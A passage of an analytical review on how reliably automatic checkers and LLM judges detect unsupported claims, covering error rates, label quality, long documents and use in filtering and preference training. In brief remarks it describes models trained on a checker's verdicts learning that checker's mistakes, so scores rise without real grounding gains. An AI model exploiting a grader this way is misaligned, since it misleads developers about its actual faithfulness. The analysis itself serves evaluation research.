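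For the grounding stage, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge on 402 answers that people had labelled, about 13% of them ungrounded. The results depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a verdict and then a second look at it, GPT-4o passed 18% of the ungrounded answers and rejected 39% of the grounded ones. With a prompt adapted from a test of short factual answers, those figures were 98% and 1%. The second prompt still had the higher plain accuracy, at 84% compared with 64%.

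Jacovi and colleagues chose the prompt with the best macro F1 for each judge. With those prompts, the false-pass rates were 32% for GPT-4o, 45% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These rates count whole answers, so a judge that finds only four of an answer's five errors still correctly fails the answer, but missing the only error in a long answer counts as a false pass.

### What a filter does with those error rates

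Suppose a developer filters training answers with one of these judges. Let $u$ be the share of ungrounded answers before filtering, $p$ the false-pass rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The share of ungrounded answers among those that survive is

$$u' = \frac{u\,p}{u\,p + (1-u)(1-a)}$$

For Gemini 1.5 Pro, $u$ is 0.13, $p$ is 0.56 and $a$ is 0.05, so the formula gives 0.0728 / (0.0728 + 0.8265) = 0.081. A judge that rejects only 5% of good answers and is right 87% of the time overall lowers the ungrounded share from 13% to about 8%. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers, 130 of them ungrounded.

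| Filter | False-pass rate | False-alarm rate | Ungrounded answers kept | Grounded answers kept | Ungrounded share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 130 | 870 | 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% | 73 | 827 | 8.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% | 59 | 774 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% | 42 | 722 | 5.4% |

GPT-4o leaves the cleanest data but discards 148 good answers to remove 88 bad ones. This may be acceptable for a filter, since answers are easy to generate. It matters more for preference pairs, where the rejected answers are also training data. If the developer paired accepted and rejected answers at random, and the judge's errors fell evenly across prompts, only about 35% of GPT-4o's pairs would contrast a grounded answer with an ungrounded one, compared with about 52% of Gemini's. Most of the other pairs would contain two grounded or two ungrounded answers,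 and 3% to 4% of all pairs would have the ungrounded answer marked as preferred.

The result also depends on how many answers were ungrounded to begin with. If only 2% are ungrounded, the Gemini judge lowers the share to 1.2%, and 85% of the answers it rejects are grounded. So if the writing model improves while the judge stays the same, most of the answers the judge rejects will be grounded.

The error rates are uncertain because they were measured on few ungrounded answers. The published rates are consistent with about 62 such answers, slightly more than 13% of the total. With a sample of that size, Gemini's false-pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 69%.

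### The judges of version 2

In December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the now obsolete 2024 judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, but kept the prompts and documents. To choose the new judges, the team compared several models on 320 answers that people had rated, using the old judging prompt and a slightly modified one. They again used macro F1, on which the two chosen models scored 65.3 and 65.2 out of 100.

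Cheng and colleagues report precision and recall, which can be used to calculate the error rates. Their figures are consistent with a set of 252 grounded answers and 68 ungrounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers (51%) and rejected 17% of the grounded ones. GPT-5 passed 22 (32%) and rejected 27%. Filtering this set with Gemini 2.5 Flash would lower the ungrounded share from 21% to 14%, and filtering it with GPT-5 would lower the share to 11%.

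These rates are no better than the older judges' rates a year earlier, but the new answers seem to have been harder to judge. On the same 320 answers, GPT-4o passed 71% of the ungrounded ones and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85%, compared with 32% and 56% in the 2024 test. Perhaps newer models make subtler errors, or the raters were stricter. A false-pass rate depends on both the judge and the set of answers, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one set will hold on another.

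The wording of the prompt still made a large difference. Switching from the old prompt to the modified one cut the share of ungrounded answers that GPT-5 passed from 72% to 32%, but raised its false alarms from 7% to 27%. Much of a judge's apparent ability is a choice of how strict to make it. Macro F1 weights both classes equally, so the prompt that scores highest on a leaderboard isn't necessarily the best one for a filter, where a false pass usually does more harm than a false alarm.

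### How good the labels are

All of these figures depend on the human labels being right. Seo, Han and colleagues (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2025) checked the labels on items from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. They first removed statements too vague to verify and claims copied almost word for word from the document. They also balanced the labels, which left 1,749 items.

Four language models judged each item. When at least one disagreed with the human label, further judges examined its reasoning. If they found no fault, two of the researchers inspected the item. Of the 344 items they inspected, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong on only the remaining 68, about a fifth.

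ExpertQA was among the worst affected. Seo and colleagues began with 50 of its items labelled supported and 50 labelled unsupported, and ended with 57 supported, 29 unsupported and 14 ambiguous. Wrong labels are probably much of the reason no checker scores far above 60% on it.

Correcting the labels also changed the ranking of checkers. Before the corrections, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine, ahead of OpenAI's o1. Afterwards it ranked fifth. Its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4. Much of the remaining gap was on items that require several steps of reasoning. On a dataset of complex claims, many about tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3, while o1 scored 75.1 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

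This method is biased because people looked only at items where a model had disagreed with the label. Corrections could only move labels towards the models' verdicts, and an error that the models shared with the annotators would have gone unnoticed. Seo and colleagues warn that the 16% of items found wrong or ambiguous shouldn't be taken as a rate for the full datasets, because they filtered and rebalanced the sample.

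Many items are ambiguous because nobody has settled how much knowledge to assume of the reader. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) gives an example from golf. According to the document, Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person yet to wear a green jacket in 1963, and he had six by 1986. A summary states that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this a paraphrase, since the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who doesn't follow golf would find no support for it. The claim is unsupported under the definition used here, which assumes that the reader has only the supplied context. However, a judge model has learned about the green jacket in training and may well pass the claim without detecting that it has used outside knowledge.

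Ding and colleagues gave such claims their own label and applied it to 2,044 sentences from summaries by several models. About 9% of the sentences needed outside knowledge and about 15% were clearly unfaithful. Of GPT-5's sentences, only 6% were clearly unfaithful, while 16% needed outside knowledge or had more than one reading. As models make fewer clear mistakes, these disputed cases make up a growing share of what a checker has to judge, and its score depends increasingly on how the annotators chose to label them.

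They also found errors in FaithBench. One passage described "this year's shortlist" for the Booker Prize and mentioned that it was the prize's 46th year. A model's summary added the year, 2014, and every annotator marked the sentence as consistent with the passage, although the passage doesn't give it. FaithBench's annotators were mostly specialists in hallucination detection, yet their agreement before discussion was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for clear-cut labels and 0.58 with "questionable" cases included, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

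Bad labels explain only part of the disagreement between checkers and human labels. When Ding and colleagues tested checkers without the disputed sentences, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 60.8% and missed about 74%. DeepSeek-V3 missed 79%, but about 90% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the annotators had consulted raised its score by only about one point.

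### Giving the judge human examples

When the difference between verdicts is hard to define, a developer can give the judge examples that people have labeled. Seo and colleagues put nine worked examples in the prompt, three for each possible verdict and all unrelated to the test items, and nearly every model improved. With the examples, o1's macro F1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study.

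Tamber and colleagues obtained a much larger gain by giving the judge examples from the same document. Every FaithBench article has ten summaries with human annotations. To check one summary, their method, FaithJudge, gives the judge the other nine with the unsupported passages marked. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. The judge passed 74 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (19%) and rejected 27 of the 203 consistent ones (13%). If those rates held for the 1,000 answers above, removing the rejected answers would lower the ungrounded share from 13% to about 3%.

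More annotated examples made the judge better at catching hallucinations and only slightly more prone to false alarms. A vote among several judges did worse than o3-mini alone. This suggests that annotations add information that more judges don't, though the other judges were also weaker models. The method also helped outside summarization. Balanced accuracy rose from 75% to 85% when the task was to describe a business from structured data.

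Some of the gain may come from repetition. Ten models that summarize the same tricky passage are likely to make the same mistake, and a judge that has seen nine marked summaries can look for that mistake in the tenth. If so, the result is good evidence that a judge can recognize known errors in a familiar document, but weaker evidence that it has become better at reading documents. In training, the same few documents could be used for many rounds of answers, so one set of annotations would remain useful, at least until the model made errors that none of the examples contained. For a large and varied training set, the cost is prohibitive. At the $40 a summary that Kim and colleagues paid for books, nine annotated answers for each of 10,000 documents would cost $3.6 million, nearly as much as having people check the training answers themselves.

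## What happens to checkers when the document is long

Most of the human labels behind these error rates are for short sources. The longest source in RAGTruth has 2,632 tokens (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026, *Fast and Faithful*). FACTS Grounding allows documents of up to 32,000 tokens, but their average length is 2,500. The novels that Kim and colleagues used average 121,000 tokens, nearly fifty times that length. Mujahid and colleagues list LongEval and LongSciVerify among the very few datasets with human labels on long documents.

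In 2022, researchers found signs of trouble at much shorter lengths. They sorted examples from ten labelled datasets by source length. Once the source passed 200 words, the three best checkers of the time all got worse, including SummaC, which compares texts sentence by sentence to cope with length. The decline was modest, and on sources of more than 500 words, two of the three still scored a supported text above an unsupported one more than 82% of the time. The short and long sources probably came largely from different datasets, so harder material may explain part of the decline.

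### Whole books

In a study by Kim and colleagues, readers labelled 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 novels. Depending on which model wrote the summary, they called 2% to 11% of the claims unfaithful and another 7% to 17% partly supported. The team tested automatic judges on 723 claims about seven of the books, leaving out partly supported claims. Readers had labelled 69 of the 723 unfaithful. GPT-4 Turbo judged every claim four times, each time with different evidence, and Claude 3 Opus judged every claim with the whole book in its prompt.

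Kim and colleagues report an F1 score for each class. The two scores and the class sizes are enough to work out how many claims of each kind the judge got wrong, to within a claim or two.

| Judge | Evidence | Unfaithful claims caught (of 69) | Faithful claims rejected (of 654) | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | none | 55 | 534 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | readers' quotations | 57 | 315 | 0.26 |
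| GPT-4 Turbo | five retrieved passages | 41 | 219 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | whole book | 28 | 48 | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | whole book | 41 | 31 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 Turbo rejected many claims when it had little evidence, including a third of the faithful ones when it had only the retrieved passages. With the whole book, its false alarms fell from 219 to 48, but it also caught 13 fewer errors. Its F1 score improved because faithful claims are so common that the drop in false alarms outweighed the extra misses. A developer who cares mainly about catching errors, and can tolerate discarding good answers, might reasonably prefer the retrieved passages.

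The readers' own quotations did poorly as evidence. They were short, and many claims about a novel don't rest on any one passage. One reader, faced with broad claims about a book of detective stories, commented, "I could recite the entire book."

Kim and colleagues conclude that even Claude 3 Opus is too unreliable to use as a judge. It missed 28 of the 69 unfaithful claims, or 41%. Removing the claims it flagged would lower the unfaithful share from 9.5% to 4.3%. But the judges in FACTS Grounding missed between 32% and 56% of ungrounded answers that same year, on documents a small fraction of the length. Those rates are for whole answers rather than individual claims, but the comparison suggests that the length of the books is not the only cause of the misses.

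The kind of claim probably matters as much. About half of the unfaithful claims the team analysed needed indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business. Nothing in the novel rules this out directly, so the reader has to infer that it is false from the father bribing people to get him his dream job. Claude 3 Opus made most of its mistakes on claims that were about things other than the story itself, that required common sense, or where it confused characters.

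The judges would do worse in practice than they did on this test, for two reasons. First, the test has no partly supported claims, which are the hardest to decide. *LongNovel* (2026), a later benchmark for summaries of novels, allows for such cases by scoring summaries from 0 to 5, where a 3 means the summary is right overall but, for example, oversimplifies a cause. Second, the judges did worst on the best writer, Claude 3 Opus. Its summaries were the most faithful, and neither judge caught any of the few errors in them, even with the whole book. Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into so small a sample, but this case matters most because training is supposed to make a model a better writer.

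### Errors that people miss

Some of the 31 false alarms by Claude 3 Opus may be real errors that the readers overlooked. People miss many errors even in very short texts. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) collected 32 amateur stories averaging 767 words and had models write three summaries of each. Three paid annotators checked every summary sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them marked the same sentence as wrong. Their agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and most researchers would take that as proof that the labels were good. They failed 35 of the 96 summaries.

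Subbiah and colleagues then tried two other methods. Three of the researchers read every summary and discussed them until they agreed; at first they were unanimous on only 46%. Separately, GPT-4 proposed possible errors and new annotators decided whether each was real. After merging the results and removing the spurious errors, the team counted 60 faulty summaries. The original annotators, who had agreed with each other almost perfectly, had missed 25 of them.

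The missed errors tend to be small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but the summary says one man did both. Only the annotators who had GPT-4's suggestions noticed. Those suggestions also led annotators to mark errors that weren't there, so somebody has to review what this method finds. The choice of annotators matters even more. In a first trial, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk passed 97% of the summaries, while workers from Upwork, another freelance platform, passed 64%.

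The best automatic checker, GPT-4 judging one claim at a time as in Kim and colleagues' study, reached 65% balanced accuracy on the merged labels. On the original annotators' labels it scored 67%, close to the researchers' 69%, so anyone with only those labels might have concluded that it matched experts. On the merged labels, however, the researchers scored 86%. Their score is inflated because the merged labels include every error they found, but this can't fully explain the 21-point gap between them and GPT-4.

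If careful annotators miss two in five faulty summaries of stories that mostly fit on a page, people checking claims about a whole novel probably miss more, even with the text at hand. Error rates measured on books may therefore be too high or too low. Some flags counted as false alarms are correct, and errors that both the judge and the readers missed aren't counted.

### The same summary in other words

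Mujahid and colleagues tested checkers without using labels. They had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should preserve the meaning, then checked whether the scores changed. A checker whose scores depend only on meaning should give the same score before and after. The test covered 260 summaries of science fiction stories (sources averaging about 6,100 tokens), 351 of court judgments (10,800 tokens) and 100 of computer science papers (14,700 tokens).

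The six checkers include two versions of SummaC and a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. BARTScore scores a summary by the probability that a language model assigns to it given the source. UniEval is a model trained to answer questions about a text's quality, including its consistency with a source. The table shows average scores for the court judgments, where the scores changed most.

| Checker | Original | Synonyms | Narrower vocabulary | Simplified | Paraphrased | Condensed | Negated | Source sentence added |
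|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| SummaC (maximum) | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| SummaC (learned weights) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
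| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Paraphrasing lowered the scores from AlignScore and the second version of SummaC by more than a quarter, and nearly halved BARTScore's. A reward based on any of these three would penalize a model for putting a court's findings in its own words. Most rewrites barely changed the MiniCheck and UniEval scores. Most averages moved less on the stories and the scientific papers, though condensing story summaries still lowered AlignScore's average from 0.18 to 0.11.

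Averages can hide changes that cancel out, so the team also measured the absolute change in each summary's score. Scores were again least stable for the court judgments, especially under AlignScore, and most stable for the scientific papers. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers often repeat the same evidence, so a reworded claim can still match it in one of them.

The largest drops, for negated summaries, are the hardest to interpret. The rewrites were supposed to introduce harmless negations, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". An automatic entailment check marked 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5% for any other rewrite. Mujahid and colleagues attribute this mostly to checking sentences in isolation. However, in an example they print, the rewrite negates the original claim that neural solvers learn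 from observations of fluid dynamics. GPT-4o evidently reversed some of the facts, and a good checker should lower its score when that happens. The real failure may therefore be AlignScore's average for the negated story summaries, which rose slightly from 0.18 to 0.20.

The rise after adding a source sentence is also mostly legitimate. A sentence copied from the document is supported, and adding one to a four-sentence summary that averages 0.52 should raise the average to about 0.62. AlignScore's average rose to 0.58. It is less clear why MiniCheck's average fell.

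The low starting scores are more worrying than most of the shifts. Expert writers produced the story summaries, yet the summaries averaged only 0.18 on AlignScore and 0.13 and 0.23 on the two versions of SummaC. The summaries surely contain some errors, but scores that low are much more likely to come from false alarms.

MiniCheck scored higher on these summaries, at 0.56, apparently because it read the whole document while the other checkers read retrieved snippets. In a separate test, Mujahid and colleagues gave MiniCheck snippets, each with one neighbouring sentence on either side. Its average fell from 0.84 to 0.53 for the court judgments, from 0.56 to 0.15 for the stories, and from 0.32 to 0.15 for the scientific papers. GPT-4 Turbo similarly raised more false alarms when Kim and colleagues gave it passages instead of the whole book. Without labels, nobody can tell whether MiniCheck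 also missed more errors when it read the whole document.

Longer snippets raised AlignScore's averages for the stories and papers as well as the court judgments. With two neighbouring sentences on each side instead of none, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.24 for the stories and from 0.15 to 0.27 for the papers. UniEval's averages rose by 0.02 or 0.03, and MiniCheck's average for the papers fell slightly.

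On court judgments and stories, AlignScore and BARTScore scores fell most for broad claims, those that resemble much of the source. MiniCheck and UniEval scores stayed fairly level until the very broadest claims. On the scientific papers, many checkers instead gave broad claims *higher* scores, again probably because a general statement about a research field may be repeated almost word for word in several papers. How much of the source a claim resembles is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to check, since a claim that combines twenty scenes of a novel can look the same on this measure as one that twenty papers repeat.

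### Reading all of the document or only part

Liu and colleagues used labelled errors to compare reading a whole document with reading part of it. They extended the input limit of a small model that marks unsupported words in an answer from 8,000 tokens to 32,000. The test documents were stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. The researchers used a language model to write answers about these documents, used prompts to add unsupported passages to half of the answers, and labelled the results with a program. The 337 cases averaged about 17,500 tokens.

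The extended model found 55% of the unsupported content, with an F1 score of 0.50. A model limited to 8,000 tokens found 6%, with an F1 score of 0.10. Calculating precision from the extended model's two figures shows that a little under half of what it flagged was unsupported.

The 6% is suspiciously low, because a checker that can't see the evidence should reject too much, as GPT-4 Turbo did in Kim and colleagues' test. Liu and colleagues explain that the relevant evidence lay outside the visible part of the document. This makes sense for contradictions, which a checker can notice only if it sees the conflicting passage, but not for pure inventions. Alternatively, the cut may have removed the answers, which follow the document in the model's input. Liu and colleagues don't describe where they cut the 95% of cases that were too long. The comparison is good evidence against giving a long document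 to a short-context checker and ignoring the overflow, but weaker evidence against retrieval or chunking, which the experiment didn't include.

The extended model was less accurate on short sources than an existing detector with the 8,000-token limit. On RAGTruth, its F1 for individual words was 0.53, against 0.62 for the existing detector. The gap was smaller for whole answers, at 77% against 79%. The extended model also didn't work equally well across its full window. In a separate test that required it to connect two places in a text, it was reliable when they were up to about 2,000 tokens apart and did poorly beyond 4,000. Most of a 17,500-token document is more than 4,000 tokens from the answer. The model is fast, though, taking 63 milliseconds to process an input of 24,000 tokens.

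It found 55% of the errors even though it seems to have trouble connecting distant passages, perhaps because it recognized some of them without the document. When a language model adds an error on request, the added text may not fit the sentences around it, or may be oddly specific. Natural errors arise when a model misreads something or fills a gap with what usually happens in such stories, so they tend to fit the rest of the answer well. The invented pressure from the character's father is one example. Planted errors are therefore probably easier to catch, although a poorly written prompt can also lead a model to add errors so slight that nobody would object to them.

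Automatic labels may also miss errors, because the language model probably made mistakes of its own when it answered questions about such long documents. If the labels cover only the planted passages, a checker that catches one of these natural errors is marked as raising a false alarm. And since half of the answers contain planted errors, false alarms affect the results less than they would in ordinary data, where most answers are error-free.

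### Where the evidence sits

A judge may also overlook evidence that is in its prompt. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* with five open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether evidence, mostly from Wikipedia, supported or refuted a claim. The researchers placed the evidence at eleven positions, from the start of the prompt to the end, and filled the rest with unrelated text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They used prompts of about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

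Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence was at the very beginning or end of the prompt, and it tended to fall as the prompt grew. On the FEVEROUS claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time when it was given only the claim and the evidence, and 62% when it was given only the claim. With the evidence at the start of a padded prompt, its accuracy was between 69% and 75%, depending on the length. With the evidence in the middle, its accuracy was between 52% and 63%, and at 16,000 tokens it was ten points lower than with no evidence.

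Using a larger model only partly prevented the loss of accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B held up better overall than the 8-billion-parameter version. But on claims about climate change, which it judged correctly 83% of the time from memory, its accuracy fell as low as 44% when the evidence was four-fifths of the way through an 8,000-token prompt. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was the most stable. On FEVEROUS, it stayed between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle, and oddly was lowest at 4,000 tokens, not 16,000.

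All five models are old, and filler about llamas is a crude stand-in for a long document because it is easy to tell apart from the evidence. In a contract, the other clauses look much like the relevant one. If current judges still show the effect, they would reject correct claims from the middle of a document more often than correct claims from its ends, and a model trained on their rewards would learn to avoid the middle. Summarizing models already lean that way. Readers in Kim and colleagues' study complained that at least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book.

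### Beyond 100,000 tokens

For preference pairs, a judge can compare two answers directly instead of checking claims. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested such judges in *LongRM* on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Below 1,000 tokens, the best of four open-weight judges picked the better answer to a question about a document almost every time. At 4,000 tokens, all four were right less than half the time, and their accuracy never fully recovered on longer inputs. One 70-billion-parameter judge scored 0% on long reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens.

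Guessing would score 50%, so poor reading alone can't explain a score of 0%. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs the judges often didn't follow the required answer format, or gave a verdict that contradicted their own explanation. The reference verdicts are also weak because they come from automatic measures, which for summaries means the old measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one proprietary judge in the wider comparison, agreed with the reference verdict on 57.5% of the summary pairs, and it is hard to know how much of the disagreement came from its own errors.

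Their remedy is useful regardless of the test's merits. They reduce a long document to the relevant passages, have strong models judge the answers against this short version, and then restore the discarded text. A judge trained on the resulting data learns to give the same verdict on the long document that the other models gave on the short one. This training, combined with a second stage meant to make verdicts match explanations, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 31.3 to 43.9. Guessing would score 37.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.9.

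Nobody appears to have published false-pass and false-alarm rates for the strongest models of late 2026 on natural errors, with human labels and inputs above 100,000 tokens. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) offers a suitable design. Its test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels, and each pair contains a true and a false version of much the same statement. A model receives the novel's text and gets credit only if it labels both claims correctly, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. However, the claims are written for the test and may not resemble the mistakes that models make in summaries.

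The closest test of a recent model is Dilmegani's *VELC-Bench* (2026), from the industry analysts AIMultiple. It has 100 claims about figures in company transcripts, and a program changed the figure in half of them by 8% to 25%. With a file of 850,000 tokens, Claude Fable 5 confirmed 45 of the 50 correct figures and rejected 47 of the 50 wrong ones. But a single figure is about the easiest thing to look up, and Claude used tools that let it search the file repeatedly instead of reading it in its context window. The scores therefore measure something closer to retrieval than to whole-document reading.

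Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) also built a searching judge for *GAVEL*, a study of summaries of legal cases that often exceed 100,000 tokens. It performed about as well as methods that read the full text, while using at least 36% fewer tokens. It looks for the facts a summary should contain, so the result concerns completeness, not support. Searching might also solve the problem of the lease, since a judge that has found the rent in clause 3 can then search for later clauses that change it, but neither test shows how often a judge would do this.

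## Experiments with filters and preference pairs

When a developer uses a checker to filter answers or sort them into preference pairs, the model trains on verdicts that were fixed before training began. It can't try out new answers on the checker, which limits how thoroughly it can exploit the checker's mistakes, but it can still learn those mistakes. If a checker tends to reject correct claims about dates, the preferred answers will contain few dates, and the trained model will probably write fewer.

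If the checker that built the training data also grades the trained model, scores will rise whether the model is better grounded or has only learned what that checker accepts. A held-out checker, which is not used in training, separates these possibilities better, although both checkers can miss the same errors.

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a measured improvement can depend on the judge. Its method, VERI-DPO, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to summarize hospital stays from patients' records. According to the checker that built the preference pairs, contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9%, a reduction of 82%. According to GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, they fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, a reduction of 45%. The first reduction is almost twice the second, but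 the gap is not an exact measure of how much the model had adapted to its checker, because the checker searched the patient's whole record and GPT-4o saw only the excerpts that the model had been given.

Some of the improvement was real. Two researchers compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model wrote each summary, and 56 of their 100 verdicts on faithfulness favoured the trained model and 18 favoured the original. But the gain carried over poorly to new data. On 1,000 patients from a later dataset with the same hospital lineage, GPT-4o's figure fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%.

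### LongReward

*LongReward*, by Zhang and colleagues, was the first such design for long inputs. A judge model, GLM-4, scores each answer from 0 to 10 on helpfulness, logic, faithfulness and completeness, and the reward is the average of the four scores. The judge scores helpfulness and logic from the question and answer alone.

The faithfulness score checks whether the answer is grounded in the document. The judge breaks the answer into statements of about a sentence each, and a retriever finds the five most relevant 128-token chunks of the document for each statement. The judge awards 1 point if the chunks fully support the statement, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The score is the average of these points times ten. Zhang and colleagues kept sentences whole because long-context models often copy sentences from the document, which makes the source easier to retrieve,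 and because whole sentences need fewer checks.

The judge reads at most 640 tokens per statement, from documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, so it depends heavily on the retriever. It also skips sentences that introduce a list or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences, so a wrong conclusion can lower only the logic score, not the faithfulness score.

Faithfulness also makes up only a quarter of the reward. If an answer invents one of its ten statements, its faithfulness score is 9 instead of 10, which lowers the reward by 0.25. One extra point for completeness offsets that loss, and more than one gives the answer a higher reward than an otherwise equal answer that invents nothing. Pairing the best of ten answers with the worst should therefore produce a clear difference in overall quality, but not necessarily in grounding.

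Zhang and colleagues trained two models on such pairs with DPO. To keep training stable, they added a small term that directly rewards the preferred answer. GPT-4o rated the models' answers to questions about long documents by comparing them with reference answers. The table gives the average ratings out of 100.

| Source of the preference pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.0 | 56.6 |
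| Reward model that never sees the document | 56.2 | 59.9 |
| Larger model's answer always preferred | 56.2 | 60.5 |
| LongReward | 59.9 | 62.1 |

LongReward did best, with gains of 4.9 and 5.5 points. On GLM-4-9B, where the gain was 5.5 points, a reward model that was not given the document produced a gain of 3.3, so much of what these ratings measure evidently has little to do with grounding.

In a separate test that measured grounding directly, GPT-4o-mini split the answers to 260 questions into facts and checked each against retrieved passages. The share of supported facts rose from 91.9% to 92.9% for Llama and from 91.4% to 93.6% for GLM. The answers also grew by about half, from 22 facts to 33 for Llama and from 18 to 28 for GLM. These figures imply that the number of unsupported facts in an average answer also rose, from roughly 1.8 to 2.3 for Llama and from 1.6 to 1.8 for GLM. Whether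 the longer answers are an improvement depends on how much harm an error does to the user.

Two of the paper's authors also compared the Llama model's answers before and after training, with the order shuffled and the models' names hidden. The trained model won 54% of the comparisons overall and lost 8%. On faithfulness alone, it won 32% and lost 4%, and the rest were ties. These results suggest that training helped, but the test had only 50 questions, and the difference in length may have revealed which model wrote each answer.

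The only experiment that isolates the faithfulness score didn't involve training. On 464 pairs of answers that people had ranked, LongReward's scores matched the human ranking 66.2% of the time. Removing either the faithfulness or the completeness score lowered agreement to 57.8%, while removing helpfulness or logic lowered it by only three or four points. When GLM-4 compared the two answers directly, agreement was 57.1%. The faithfulness score therefore helps the reward match people's preferences, but nobody trained a model on the other three scores alone to see what faithfulness adds to the training result.

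### A cheaper judge for long inputs

LongReward needs tens of judge calls per answer, so scoring ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts takes well over a million calls. Zhang and colleagues suggested training a small reward model to replace these calls, but Tang and colleagues showed that existing reward models fail on inputs of more than about 4,000 tokens. Extending a model's context window by standard methods improved its judgments somewhat on long inputs but made them clearly worse on short ones.

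The first stage of LongRM training teaches a reward model, given the full document, to match the grades that stronger models gave after reading only the relevant passages. In the second stage, several strong models score each answer separately, and their majority decides which of two answers is better. The reward model then trains on pairs of explanations like those it writes, in which the preferred explanation agrees with the majority's verdict and the other doesn't.

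Before training, the smallest of the trained models, with 7 billion parameters, picked the better answer in 0.8% of comparisons at 128,000 tokens, four times its normal input limit. After training, it did so in 73.9%. At 4,000 tokens its accuracy was 65.4% both before and after, so the training mainly fixed the drop in accuracy on very long inputs. Its accuracy on a standard short-input test hardly changed, but another model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

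Tang and colleagues also used this reward model as a filter. Llama-3.1-8B wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, the reward model picked one, and Llama trained on the picks. Its average score on a set of long-document tasks rose from 35.0 to 35.9. Artificial tasks improved the most, from 57.9 to 60.7, while summarization rose only from 9.0 to 9.3. When the picks came from a version of the reward model without the long-input training, the average fell to 34.6. The better reward model did produce a better Llama, but choosing between two answers leaves little room for improvement. None of these scores measures grounding directly.

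### Getting usable pairs from weak checkers

Because checkers are unreliable, another approach is to use their verdicts more selectively. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, had two checkers that need little compute rank pairs of summaries, and kept only the pairs that both ranked the same way. One checker was the version of SummaC with learned weights. The other, SBERTScore, measures how similar a summary's sentences are to those of the source.

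This might work because agreement makes a label more likely to be right. If two checkers each rank 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of the pairs, and 84% of those labels are right. In the experiments, the checkers disagreed on 27% to 37% of the pairs. But filtering by agreement can't remove mistakes that both checkers make.

The team used AlignScore and another checker, FactCC, to evaluate the results. The AlignScore of BART, an older and small summarization model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 on news articles. Newer models started higher and gained less. A 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 went from 82.5 to 83.2. FactCC scores also rose in every case.

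Dropping the disputed pairs was less important than the paper suggests. It raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 settings and lowered it in five, compared with training on both checkers' labels, including the contradictory ones. The similarity of the two summaries in a pair also seems to have mattered. BART scored about 86 when they were nearly identical, but only 72 when one came from random sampling and was worded very differently. Nearly identical summaries give the model fewer differences to learn from besides the factual ones.

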